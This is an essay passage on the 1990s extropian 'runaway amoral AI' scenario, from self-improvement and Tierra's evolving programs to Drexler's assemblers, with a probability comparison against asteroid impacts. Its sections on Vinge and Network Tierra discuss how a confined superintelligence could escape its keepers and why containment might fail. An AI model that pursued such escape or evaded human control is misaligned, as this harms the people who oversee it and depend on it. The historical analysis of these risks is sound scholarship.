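# The runaway amoral AI scenario of the extropians and transhumanists, and how its probability compares with that of an asteroid impact

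## The scenario and the terms needed to judge it

In the 1990s, a loose network of technology enthusiasts who called themselves extropians or transhumanists discussed one way the inventions they most wanted might kill everyone. In this scenario, an artificial system improves or evolves without human help, outgrows its makers, and uses advanced nanotechnology for its own ends. "Runaway amoral AI" is a convenient label for the idea, not a phrase taken from a particular writer. "Runaway" means that the system's abilities grow through its own activity, faster than people can follow or stop, and "amoral" means that it is indifferent to human interests.

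Runaway AI and a large enough asteroid impact could each end the human species, which invites a comparison of their probabilities. Astronomers can estimate roughly how often large impacts happen, but nobody has a comparable record for runaway AI. The two probabilities therefore rest on different kinds of evidence, even where the numbers are similar.

The scenario has four steps:

1. A system improves itself, or evolves, without people directing each change.
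2. Its abilities come to exceed those of humans.
3. It has aims in which people do not figure.
4. It gains power over the physical world, in the classic version through molecular nanotechnology.

The four need not occur in this order, since a system may have the wrong aims from the start, but the catastrophe requires all of them. A program that rewrites itself but never becomes more capable than a competent engineer is probably a manageable problem. A machine far more capable than any human, with human welfare among its aims, is roughly what the transhumanists hoped for.

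### Self-improvement, evolution and superintelligence

According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the statistician I. J. Good gave the first clear statement of runaway improvement in 1965. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats every human at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it beyond question. His argument gives more reason to think improvement could continue than to think it would be fast. If each generation is much harder to design than the last, improvement will be slow or level off.

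Good's loop starts with a machine already above human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young extropian, proposed starting below that level. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) described Yudkowsky's "seed AI" as something that would begin as a simple program of moderate intelligence and could make itself smarter and smarter by modifying its own code.

Evolution is the other route. Artificial life means human-made systems, in software or in matter, that reproduce, vary and evolve. Nobody has to design the improvements, because imperfect copying produces variants and those that leave more copies take over. This selection can change a system's aims as well as its abilities, and it favours usefulness to people only when that helps a variant spread. A lineage could therefore drift away from human purposes even if no programmer had specified them badly.

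Either route ends in superintelligence. In version 2.1 of the World Transhumanist Association's *Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) defined this as an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. He distinguished a weak form, a human-like mind that runs faster, from a strong form that is also qualitatively smarter. Speeding up a dog's brain, for example, would not make it a human one. Even the weak form would be formidable, since a mind running a thousand times faster than a human one would do a thousand years of human thinking in a year.

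Predictions of when greater-than-human intelligence would arrive varied. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called its creation "imminent". A decade later Bostrom reported that many transhumanists, but not all, expected it before 2050. He could give figures for the hardware. Common estimates of the brain's processing power ran from 10^14 to 10^17 instructions per second or more, and IBM expected its Blue Gene/L computer, then under construction, to reach about 2 × 10^14. He conceded that it was harder to estimate how long the software would take. Matching the brain's speed does not by itself produce a mind, so these figures are better evidence that the second step is possible than for any particular date.

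Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A hard takeoff is sudden and a soft one is gradual. Some transhumanists thought an abrupt change likely, while others, as *A History of Transhumanist Thought* records, thought AI would more probably never bring any very sudden change. The disagreement matters because a soft takeoff leaves people time to notice that a system has the wrong aims and respond.

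### Indifference and malevolence

The story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice illustrates the difference between amoral and malevolent. An apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot make it stop, so the house floods. A malevolent broom would be trying to harm him, but this one only fetches water, and whether he drowns has no bearing on that task.

A system has an "aim" in this sense if it reliably steers events toward some outcome, even if it has no feelings or consciousness. Bostrom warned that a superintelligence with goals "amounting to indifference or hostility to human welfare" could cause human extinction. Indifference arises more easily because it may result simply from leaving human welfare out of the system's goals, while hostility needs some cause of its own. An indifferent system harms people only when its projects compete with them for something they need, such as land,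 energy or the matter in their bodies. How much it can then take depends on its physical power.

### Molecular nanotechnology as the route to physical power

A program needs some way to manipulate matter, and in the classic scenario it uses an assembler. K. Eric Drexler described this proposed machine in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the first book on molecular nanotechnology, which is the manufacture of objects by placing atoms or molecules under exact control. An assembler would have one or more submicroscopic robotic arms controlled by a computer. An arm would hold a reactive molecule against the workpiece at a chosen spot, where a chemical reaction would bond it, and then fetch the next molecule. Ribosomes, the structures in living cells that build proteins from amino acids, already do something similar. An advanced assembler could build almost any chemically stable structure, including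 another assembler.

Bostrom wrote that mature nanotechnology would turn manufacturing into a software problem. The maker would need a detailed design, a sequence of instructions and some common raw material. Nanotechnology fitted the scenario well because a superintelligence would excel at producing the design and instructions. Machines that copied themselves could then manufacture in large quantities. Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* looked forward to desktop factories that could copy themselves in hours. If each copy took three hours, one machine would become about a trillion after forty doublings, or five days, provided that energy and materials lasted.

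"Grey goo" is a different danger, in which a mindless replicator escapes by accident and consumes the biosphere. Bostrom thought that fairly simple engineering safeguards could make that accident extremely improbable, and he worried much more about replicators that somebody had designed to destroy. A superintelligence with assemblers would be closer to the second case, because it could leave the safeguards out. Whether general assemblers are possible is disputed, and the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley denied that they are. The fourth step does not depend on them, because any other source of sufficient physical power would serve.

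### Why optimists discussed the danger

Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California, and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988. By Goertzel's account, they printed fifty copies. The Extropians mailing list, where much of the later argument about AI took place, followed in 1991, and the Extropy Institute in 1992. At the institute's first conference, in 1994, the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote on how robots would inevitably supersede humans, according to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, and Drexler also spoke.

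Transhumanism is the broader term. Transhumanists hold that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits. Extropians were transhumanists with mostly libertarian politics and a marked confidence about the future. "Practical optimism" was one of the seven principles that More (1998) set out for them in *The Extropian Principles*, and the British journalist McClellan (1995) called them a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" in *The Tomorrow People*. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was meant to include the whole political spectrum and be more academically respectable. The two circles overlapped a good deal. The group that wrote *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg et al., 1998) included the extropians More and Morrow as well as Bostrom and Pearce.

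The extropians' hopes depended on the same technologies as the scenario. Max More listed artificial intelligence, artificial life and molecular nanotechnology among the developments that would transform life for the better. The Extropy Institute expected robots small enough to enter a cell and repair its DNA, which would lead to an end to ageing and disease, and one contributor to its FAQ guessed that this was 20 or 25 years away. Because the extropians thought assemblers and superintelligence were coming, they had reason to fear them as well as to hope for them. They also hoped to live indefinitely, so they had an unusual amount to lose if the species did not survive.

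Writers differed in how much weight they gave the danger. Max More favoured both "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" and "surging ahead", and most of his text concerns the benefits. Bostrom called the study of the dangers an essential part of the transhumanist agenda. He also argued that superintelligence should, if possible, come before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help to control the risks of nanotechnology but nanotechnology could not help to control those of superintelligence. On that view, superintelligence was both the most dangerous invention and a form of protection, so an optimist had a practical reason to ask what its aims would be.

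Some in the movement would not have considered the outcome a loss. Moravec told the writer Mark Dery in 1993 that people would be left behind like the second stage of a rocket, and that "what really matters in the long run is what's left over". Goertzel, who quotes the exchange, acknowledges that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, but he found the attitude dangerous and hard to reconcile with More's talk of benevolence. So extropians could disagree about whether replacing humans would be bad, as well as about whether it would happen.

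### Frequency and subjective probability

A frequency estimate is the number of times a kind of event has happened over a long period, divided by the length of that period. It is a fair guide to the future as long as the conditions that produced the past events still hold. Human history cannot give a rate for events that would end it, because nobody would be left to record one. Craters on the Moon, however, provide a record of impacts that does not depend on anyone surviving on Earth.

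A subjective probability measures how strongly a person believes that something will happen. Someone who puts an event at 10 percent should regard a bet at nine to one against as fair. People can revise these probabilities in response to evidence, and over many questions one can check whether about a tenth of the events that a forecaster put at 10 percent happened. That check is of little use for an event that has never happened and would kill the forecasters. Bostrom admitted that any estimate of the total probability of such a disaster includes "a large subjective factor". Asteroid estimates also involve some judgement, mainly about how many people an impact of a given size would kill, but the rate of impacts comes from observation.

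To turn a rate into a probability, suppose that events arrive independently at a constant average rate of *r* per year. Divide a period of *T* years into *n* short slices. The chance that one slice passes without an event is about 1 − *rT*/*n*, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *rT*/*n*)^*n*, which approaches exp(−*rT*) as the slices shrink. The chance of at least one event is what remains:

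P = 1 − exp(−*rT*)

For an event that happens on average once in 100 million years, *r* is 10^−8 per year. Over a century, *rT* is 10^−6 and P is 0.0000009999995, or about one in a million. When *rT* is this small, multiplying the rate by the time gives almost the same answer as the formula. Over 100 million years, though, multiplying would give 100 percent instead of the formula's 63 percent.

The same formula can convert a probability over a longer period into a yearly rate, but the result can mislead. Suppose, for illustration, that someone believes there is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe within a century. Solving for *r* gives about 0.00105 per year, or one catastrophe in roughly 950 years. This resembles a frequency only because the calculation assumes that the danger is the same every year. On Bostrom's account, the AI systems of 2003 posed no threat to human existence, and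 a serious risk would arise only as machines approached human ability. The yearly danger would then start near zero and change with what people build.

The four steps give a subjective estimate some structure. The probability of the whole scenario is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If each were one in two, the product would be about 6 percent; if each were one in ten, it would be one in 10,000. For the product to be as low as one in a million, like the event above, four equal steps would each need a probability of about 3 percent. Someone can therefore consider every step unlikely and still think the scenario more probable than that event. A known weakness of this method is that people who forget the "given the first" and treat the steps as unrelated tend to get too low a number.

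### Catastrophe, existential catastrophe and extinction

Two estimates may also differ because they concern different outcomes. A global catastrophe does serious harm to people across the world, but humanity may recover from it. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 3 to 6 percent of the world's population without threatening the species. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom gave an example of such a loss, in which the first superintelligence serves only its programmers or the company that commissioned it. Most people would permanently lose their share of the future, though not everyone would have to die.

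The probability of an asteroid impact depends heavily on which outcome is being estimated. Small asteroids far outnumber large ones, so impacts that could cause a global catastrophe are much more frequent than impacts that could leave no survivors. Comparing an AI estimate for existential catastrophe with an asteroid estimate for extinction makes AI look worse than a like-for-like comparison would. AI looks less dangerous than it would in a like-for-like comparison if its estimate is for extinction and the asteroid estimate is for global catastrophe.

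Bostrom compared the two risks in 2003. He listed "an apocalyptic asteroid impact" among the "lesser existential risks", thought that a system for detecting dangerous objects early would probably be worth its cost, and warned that such risks must not distract from more probable disasters. He gave no separate figure for asteroids or AI, so his ranking does not show how far apart he thought their probabilities were.

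## 1986 to 1993: self-reproducing programs, molecular assemblers and the first warnings

The scenario combines two ideas that were decades old when Drexler published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. The older one is a machine that builds copies of itself. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann imagined such a machine surrounded by spare parts, with arms to pick them up, a computer to control the arms, and a description of the whole machine. It would follow the description to assemble a second machine, then give that machine a copy of the description so that it could build a third. This mechanical world was too complicated to analyse, so von Neumann followed a suggestion from his colleague Stanislaw Ulam and replaced it with a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that all change state at the same time, each following a fixed rule based on its neighbours' states. Farmer and Belin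 (1990) explain in *Artificial Life* that he found a pattern on the grid that builds a copy of itself from its own description.

The other idea was I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Unlike von Neumann's self-copying machine, Good's becomes cleverer, and it doesn't have to copy itself to do so. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge quotes the passage and complains that Good understood the runaway but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences.

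### Drexler's assemblers and replicators

Drexler's assembler is a von Neumann machine at the scale of molecules. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, its arm would hold a reactive molecule in place and also supply energy by physical force, so that it could drive reactions that would not otherwise be favourable. Drexler wrote that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist", and the phrase "universal assembler" occurs in *Engines of Creation* only as a section heading.

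In the book, Drexler also discussed technical AI, his term for systems that do engineering rather than imitate people. Such fast automated engineers could greatly shorten the time between a first crude assembler and a mature technology, and they would not need to care about people to do this work well. Vinge reports that Drexler expected superhuman intelligences in the near future but believed people could confine them, examine their results and use those results safely.

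The replicators Drexler warned about did not need to be intelligent. In a passage quoted in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, a later study of how fast such machines could physically spread, he imagined artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time. Even these could crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with foliage that nothing could eat. Tough artificial "bacteria" that could digest almost anything might blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. The argument is that engineered replicators would compete with living things for the same light and matter, and might use designs that natural evolution never reached. Drexler was describing what could happen if nobody had prepared for them.

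*Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports that he had changed his mind and no longer thought large-scale molecular manufacturing needed self-replicating machines, although he still thought runaway replicators were theoretically possible. An accident is therefore easier to avoid, but this is less reassuring about a system that has its own reasons to build replicators.

### Farmer and Belin's forecast

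J. Doyne Farmer was a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin worked at a law firm. They wrote their paper for a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who had asked where the participants' efforts would lead in fifty to a hundred years. Farmer and Belin answered that people would probably see living organisms designed by humans but able to reproduce and evolve by themselves. They expected this to be the most significant event since the emergence of human beings.

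They needed criteria for deciding whether something artificial was alive, but found no single property that worked. Each one either included things that are clearly not alive or excluded things that are. Requiring reproduction, for instance, would exclude mules. So they listed eight properties, which they called incomplete and imprecise, and applied them to the computer viruses of the day.

| Property of living things | Computer viruses around 1990 |
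|---|---|
| Life is a pattern, not a particular piece of matter | A virus is a pattern in a computer's memory or on a disk |
| It reproduces, or related organisms do | A virus copies itself to other machines |
| It stores a description of itself, as DNA does | A virus stores its own program |
| It has a metabolism, or uses another organism's | A virus uses the electrical energy of its host computer |
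| It interacts with its environment | A virus senses changes in the computer and responds to them |
| Its parts depend on one another, so it can die | Erasing one or more instructions can kill a virus |
| It survives small disturbances | A virus tolerates slight electrical noise, but changes to its program usually break it |
| Its lineage can evolve | Viruses change mainly because programmers rewrite them |

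Farmer and Belin regarded life as a matter of degree, so a virus that fell short on the last two rows was partly alive. The two shortcomings are connected, because if almost every random change breaks a program, mutation cannot supply working variants for selection to act on. They said the central problem of their field was probably to find self-reproducing patterns robust enough to evolve towards greater complexity. They still thought it likely that somebody would eventually create a virus with a robust capacity to evolve, because computers were becoming more common, more complex and more connected. A self-copying program had already stopped work at many American universities and laboratories in 1988. The growth in computing was a good reason to expect viruses to spread, but a weaker reason to expect brittle programs to become able to evolve.

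Farmer and Belin's argument about speed begins with the difference between Darwinian and Lamarckian evolution. In Darwinian evolution, variation is random and animals cannot pass on what they acquire during their lives. Lamarck thought they could, so that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked offspring. He was wrong about animals, but Farmer and Belin pointed out that culture does work this way, because people hand on what they have learned and design improvements instead of waiting for chance ones. In perhaps fifty thousand years, culture had enabled humans to travel to the Moon, but it had not changed the human brain, whose limits also limit culture.

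Artificial life would remove that restriction, because people can edit the genome of a computer-based organism directly. At first they would do so for commercial reasons, much as engineers revise the blueprints of a car. Later the organisms might be intelligent enough to edit their own genomes. Farmer and Belin expected this to speed up evolution as dramatically as the arrival of culture had.

The conclusion holds only for an organism that understands its own design. A giraffe that wants longer-necked calves must know which genes to change, and Farmer and Belin themselves said the process requires the ability to anticipate the effects of a change. An organism with that ability is already a competent engineer, so this kind of fast artificial evolution is Good's loop with reproduction added. Organisms that do not understand their own code, and have no human to edit it, must rely on random mutation.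 They may still evolve quickly because computers are fast, but the Lamarckian argument is no reason to expect it.

Farmer and Belin estimated their dates by treating hardware and software separately. Computing power had grown about a thousandfold every twenty years, or doubled roughly every two. They assumed the brain had 10^10 neurons, each switching at 100 bits per second, or 10^12 bits per second in total, and expected computers to equal it by about 2025. If their estimate of the brain's speed was wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date would move by only twenty years. They had no similar trend for software. If only a few conceptual breakthroughs were missing, artificial life should fully emerge by the middle of the twenty-first century, but if the field faced a long series of piecemeal discoveries, it might take significantly longer. The forecast of fifty to a hundred years therefore depends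 mostly on a judgement about breakthroughs, with little support from the hardware calculation.

Farmer and Belin thought artificial life would come whether or not scientists studied it, because it would be profitable. One of their examples was a NASA study of machines that would mine aluminium on the Moon and copy themselves. The study concluded that 100 metric tons of initial equipment would be enough. Farmer and Belin most feared a military disaster. A country that built self-reproducing war machines might later be unable to dismantle them, even if it wanted to. A war between such armies would destroy the countries that had built them and leave behind life forms possibly more hostile than their makers. This differs from the fear of an indifferent machine, because people would have designed these machines to fight. They came closer to the amoral scenario in also expecting economic pressure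 to produce artificial organisms at least as intelligent as people, which might then compete with humans.

They did not want the work to stop. Humans might be the first species to create its own successor, and they thought that shunning artificial life without deeper consideration would be "a shallow anthropocentrism". They hoped people would shape the organisms' drives early, while it was still possible. They also admitted to being intentionally provocative.

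Farmer and Belin wrote very little about containment. They described VENUS, a simulation by Steen Rasmussen and colleagues in which small programs mutate and compete inside a computer's memory. Those programs could run only in a highly specialised environment, so they could not get into the operating system. Farmer and Belin said that all responsible researchers in artificial life took the same precaution. A few months earlier, Farmer had helped persuade a newcomer to adopt it.

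### Tierra

Thomas Ray, a rain forest ecologist at the University of Delaware, was new to the study of self-reproducing programs. In the late 1970s a programmer at MIT had told him, during a lesson in the board game Go, that computer programs could copy themselves. Ray saw at once that programs that copied themselves imperfectly might evolve. People laughed when he finally proposed the experiment to a graduate seminar at Delaware.

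Levy (1992) writes in *Artificial life* that Ray first planned to let the programs compete in the real memory of an isolated personal computer, which he would label "containment facility" and fit with metal bars across the disk drive and serial port. Somebody might still have carried a program out, through negligence or on purpose, and natural selection would have favoured the programs that were hardest to eradicate. When Ray visited Los Alamos in late 1989, Farmer and his colleague Chris Langton suggested that he instead simulate an imaginary computer inside the real one and write the organisms in a language that only the imaginary computer could run.

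They also warned him that random mutations would probably wreck his programs. Ray designed the imaginary computer's language around this problem, and *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes two features that he borrowed from molecular biology. The first is a small instruction set, with only 32 instructions, which is of the same order as the 64 codons of the genetic code. By his count, a language used for the programming game Core War had about 10^11, including the numbers attached to its instructions. The second is the way a program jumps from one part of its code to another. Jumps ordinarily name an exact address, but a jump in Tierra is followed by a short pattern of zeros and ones, and the computer looks for the nearest complementary pattern, much as a protein binds to a molecule of the right shape wherever it meets one.

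A run begins with one program of 80 instructions, which Ray called the ancestor, in a memory with room for 60,000. The ancestor finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end and subtracts their addresses to get its length. It then allocates a free block of that length and copies itself there, one instruction at a time. The copy gets its own simulated processor and does the same. The ancestor takes 839 steps to make its first copy and 813 to make each later one.

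All the programs share the real processor, which runs a short slice of each in turn. When the memory is about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper begins to remove programs, mostly old ones and those that make many errors. The system also flips bits at random, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. A variant spreads if it leaves more copies than its competitors, without anyone scoring the programs or choosing which survive.

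Ray first ran the system on the night of 3 January 1990. He had expected to spend years getting it to produce evolution, but, as he told Levy, "I never had to write another creature." Programs of 79 instructions soon overtook the ancestor because they needed slightly less processor time to copy themselves. Then programs of 45 instructions appeared, although Ray had thought a program needed at least about 60 to reproduce.

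A single flipped bit can produce such a program. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. If one bit changes the first pattern into the second, the program treats the start of its copying routine as its own end, calculates its length as 45 and makes a daughter that lacks the routine. The daughter could not reproduce on its own, but Ray's rules let programs read and run one another's code and stopped them only from overwriting it. When the daughter searches for the missing pattern, it may find it in a neighbour and use the neighbour's routine to copy itself. This parasite spreads quickly because it is short. If hosts become scarce, most parasites have no routine within reach and die off, and the hosts then recover.

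An arms race followed. Some hosts became resistant, and a parasite of 51 instructions got around the resistance of one of them. Hyper-parasites then appeared. When a parasite used a hyper-parasite's altered routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor, which went on to copy the hyper-parasite. In populations of closely related hyper-parasites, programs of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce only next to others of their kind, and programs of 27 instructions invaded these groups by intercepting control as it passed between neighbours. "They kept coming up with ways to exploit each other," Ray told the University of Delaware Messenger in 1992, though none of the programs had intentions.

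Parasites could also preserve variety. Ray started one community with hosts of 20 different sizes and switched mutation off. After 30 million instructions only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he repeated the trial with a parasite added, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite.

In most earlier simulations the programmer decided what counted as success, but in Tierra a program succeeded by whatever means let it leave copies of itself among the others. Ray cites the theorist Peter Cariani, who thought that such devices would not be useful to people because their standards might well diverge from human ones. Tierra was a small and harmless demonstration that selection can produce behaviour its designer neither specified nor foresaw. It is therefore easy to see how evolved programs could be indifferent to human aims, but the scenario also requires them to reach superhuman ability, which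 needs a different kind of evidence.

### Where the evolution stalled

Ray called a system living if it copied itself and was capable of open-ended evolution, meaning that it could evolve structures or processes its creator had not designed or foreseen. Tierra meets that definition. A runaway needs evolution that is open-ended in a stronger sense, with new abilities accumulating without limit. The arms race above gives little sign of this, since every program in it was the same length as the ancestor or shorter, and the first parasite was the ancestor's first 45 instructions with one bit changed.

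Longer runs gave less clear-cut results. In runs of up to 2.86 billion instructions, with conditions that favoured neither small nor large programs, the population stayed near the ancestor's size for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Then, within one or two million instructions, programs 400 to 800 instructions long took over. Ray had not seen these communities move to substantially larger sizes, and two populations later died out, probably because the mutation rate was too high for their longer genomes. In a run that rewarded size, genomes grew past 23,000 instructions, so Tierra had no simple limit on length. But long programs are not necessarily capable, especially when the system rewards length.

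Four years later, Ray (1995) argued in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* that a program of 20 to 60 bytes that copies itself quickly beats a far more complex one that takes longer to copy, and that in Tierra "there is just no need to do anything more complicated". He called it an open question whether evolution could achieve great complexity in computers. Successful experiments had generally used programs of under a hundred bytes.

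One could reply that the experiments were tiny. At about 800 instructions per copy, the longest run allowed only a few million births, fewer than the number of bacteria in a small flask. More computing power would allow longer runs, but if Ray's diagnosis is right, these would not help, because selection would keep favouring short, fast copiers as long as the environment rewarded nothing else.

Ray hoped that digital evolution would follow the same course as life on Earth. Life remained single-celled for nearly three billion years, until complex animals appeared quite suddenly in the Cambrian explosion, about 600 million years ago. If all evolving systems behave like this, the right conditions might set off a similar explosion of digital life. But life on Earth is one case, and the long wait could equally mean that such transitions are rare. Ray also asked his readers to imagine robots, made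 of metal and silicon, who had never seen carbon-based life. Their engineers would think carbon a poor material for a computer, and Ray agreed. He argued that if evolution could make a human mind out of carbon, it should do at least as well in a medium built for processing information.

That last argument confuses a medium's suitability for computing with its suitability for evolution. Ordinary machine code is excellent for computing but terrible for evolution, because almost no random change to it leaves a working program, and Ray had to invent a special language for this reason. The human brain shows that evolution can produce intelligence under some conditions, given enough time. It does not show that software evolution will do so in any particular system, and the Tierra experiments provide no example of it. The experiments therefore do not establish that software can evolve in the open-ended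 way a runaway requires. They do show that getting started was much easier than the experts at Los Alamos had believed, which is a reason for some caution about calling the rest impossible. They are also not evidence against evolution in which an intelligent system writes the variations, as some AI systems of the 2020s do, because that is the Lamarckian case.

### The safety of a networked Tierra

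Ray's remedy was to give Tierra a larger and more varied world by running it in the spare time of thousands of computers on the internet. Processor time would be plentiful where users were asleep, so selection might favour programs that migrated around the planet each day to stay on its dark side and, later, programs that could detect where processor time was available. He particularly hoped that something like specialised cells would evolve, with different parts of one organism running different code. Ray (1995) reports that nobody at a workshop expected this to arise on a single machine.

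People asked whether such organisms could escape. Ray (1995), in *Containment*, replied that on any real machine they were only data. An organism could move only if the Tierra software sent its code to another copy of Tierra, and that software did not evolve. He compared this to email, writing that humans are beyond control and sometimes malicious, but their messages do not harm the network because the mail program only passes them on. To keep the organisms from flooding the network, he planned strict limits on traffic, and he could also charge them for access so that they would evolve to use the network less.

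Ray adds in *Network Tierra FAQ* that organisms could not reach the disk or any memory outside the block set aside for them. If an organism requested a network address, the software would substitute the closest address of a participating machine. Sun Microsystems hired an independent expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the project's security. Ray assembled computers from several institutions so that Shimomura could experiment on a working network during the workshop, but according to *A network experiment*, Shimomura did not want to do so at that point.

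This argument is strong for organisms like Tierra's, because the special language that lets them evolve also makes them inert everywhere else. The protection depends on the Tierra software having no exploitable faults, since selection would favor any organism that happened on a fault that gave it more processor time. The email comparison is weaker than it looks, because a message that is only data to the mail program can still persuade its reader to do something harmful.

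Ray's commercial plans also created a way for the organisms to escape. He wanted biologists to explore the reserve for useful organisms, breed them and sell them as software. To make this software faster, the sellers might translate it into code that ran directly on ordinary computers, and the organism would then no longer be just data. Ray meant to "neuter" such products so that they could not copy themselves, and to use them where no mutations occurred. These precautions are sensible, but containment would then depend on the care of each company selling the product instead of on a technical barrier.

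### Moravec's successors and Vinge's singularity

Hans Moravec knew the nanotechnology argument from the start, having reviewed *Engines of Creation* for *Technology Review* in the year it appeared (Moravec 1986, *Book Review*). Two years later, his book *Mind Children* described intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, which would eventually take over from people as children do from parents. Farmer and Belin referred their readers to that book for more on the comparison of brains and computers. Like them, Moravec thought people might welcome being succeeded. However, the word "children" assumes that the robots would inherit something from people that would make the succession welcome. Tierra's parasites descended from a program that Ray wrote, but they inherited nothing of that kind from him.

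Vinge, who presented his essay at a NASA symposium in March 1993, was less cheerful about it. He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity, because he expected existing ways of predicting the future to fail at that point, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from an AI project, but large computer networks might also "wake up", close links with computers might make people superhuman, or biology might improve the human brain.

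Vinge took seriously the possibility that none of this would happen. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the hardware might be short by as much as ten orders of magnitude. In the reprinted version of the essay, Vinge says the strongest argument against a Singularity concerns software, and he offers a half-serious law that the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add a fixed amount to what software could do, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only linear progress in ability.

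But Vinge thought nobody could prevent the Singularity if it was possible. He argued that each advance in automation gave such economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. He wrote that the result could be "pretty bad". The human race might become physically extinct, and even that might not be the worst outcome, because superhuman beings could treat people as people treat animals. They might also have uses for minds of roughly human ability, perhaps as components in larger systems. Some of these minds might be so narrowly dedicated to one task that people of Vinge's time would have considered them insane. He gave no probability for any of these outcomes.

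Vinge also rejected Drexler's idea of confinement. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner. Given years to think, Vinge argued, the prisoner would surely find a way out. He also doubted that people could build rules into the machine, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than machines without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous models.

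The argument applies to a machine that people want to use. Such a machine must send out answers, and people must act on them, which gives it an influence on the world that Tierra's organisms never had. The argument does not show that confinement is impossible in every case, because extra time does not help a machine that has no way out. Drexler's proposal to examine the results works only while the examiners can understand them, and a machine's most valuable designs may be the ones they cannot follow. Vinge's objection to built-in rules depends on how much the rules would reduce a machine's ability, which he did not estimate. He wrote that people, as the initiators, could still set initial conditions that would make the outcome less hostile to them.

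## 1996 to 2001: the debate among the extropians

The extropians debated Vinge's 1993 essay, but Robin Hanson, an economist, complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to examine any one point closely. In 1998 he therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen of them did, including Bostrom, Max More, Yudkowsky and Hanson himself. Good, Drexler and Moravec were invited but did not contribute. Vinge replied to the comments, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list.

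### Bostrom on nanotechnology and park benches

Bostrom thought superintelligence and mature nanotechnology were the two most important future technologies. He left open which would arrive first, because he expected either to lead fairly soon to the other. A superintelligence, he wrote, should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. Nanotechnology would make it easy to build hardware more powerful than the brain. Researchers could then run neural networks or genetic algorithms on that hardware, and he guessed that these would produce intelligence in perhaps a few years. If the software proved too hard, people might scan outstanding human brains and run them as fast programs, which transhumanists call uploading. If uploading also failed, superintelligence would have to wait until somebody solved the software problem.

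The scenario depends on superintelligence leading to nanotechnology, and Bostrom gave less support for that than for the reverse. He offered two ways to get from nanotechnology to superintelligence, but assumed that a superintelligence could work out how to build assemblers and get them built. If it could not, he wrote, the world might still change radically in a very short time, but nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days.

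Bostrom also disputed Vinge's claim that nobody could know anything about the world after superintelligence. If that were true, people would have no reason to try to make that world turn out well. Bostrom thought the best guide to it was the machine's values, because its makers could influence them and its technology would let it reshape the world to suit them. He argued that the machine would not abandon those values just because it was intelligent, since the urge to rebel and pursue a worthier goal is at most a feature of human psychology. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

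The bench-maker is clearly an amoral AI. Bostrom doubted that anyone would build it, which is reasonable if the makers know what they are building. He allowed that a superintelligence might end up with values nobody intended, but said this would take a serious mistake. Such a mistake seems easier to make with genetic algorithms, which Bostrom suggested using. A genetic algorithm keeps the programs that score well on a test, and its users may not know how those programs would behave outside the test.

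Hal Finney (1998), a software developer, also thought that people could predict something about superhuman minds. A butterfly doesn't understand humans, but it avoids large animals, which helps it escape people trying to catch it. Humans might likewise foresee a few simple things about minds far beyond their own. Anyone estimating the chance that a superintelligence would harm people has to agree with Bostrom and Finney at least this far, because Vinge's stronger claim leaves no basis for an estimate.

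### Whether the takeoff would be sudden

Hanson accepted that new kinds of minds, including uploads, would probably appear within a century, but not that smarter machines would make still smarter ones at an ever faster rate. He wrote that some people imagine a single engineer that redesigns itself to be 1 percent smarter and can then do the same again in less time, assuming the task stays equally hard.

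To see how much depends on that assumption, suppose that the first redesign takes a month. If the task never gets harder, the next takes 1/1.01 months, the one after that 1/1.01², and so on. The total time is

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 1/(1 − 1/1.01) = 101 months.

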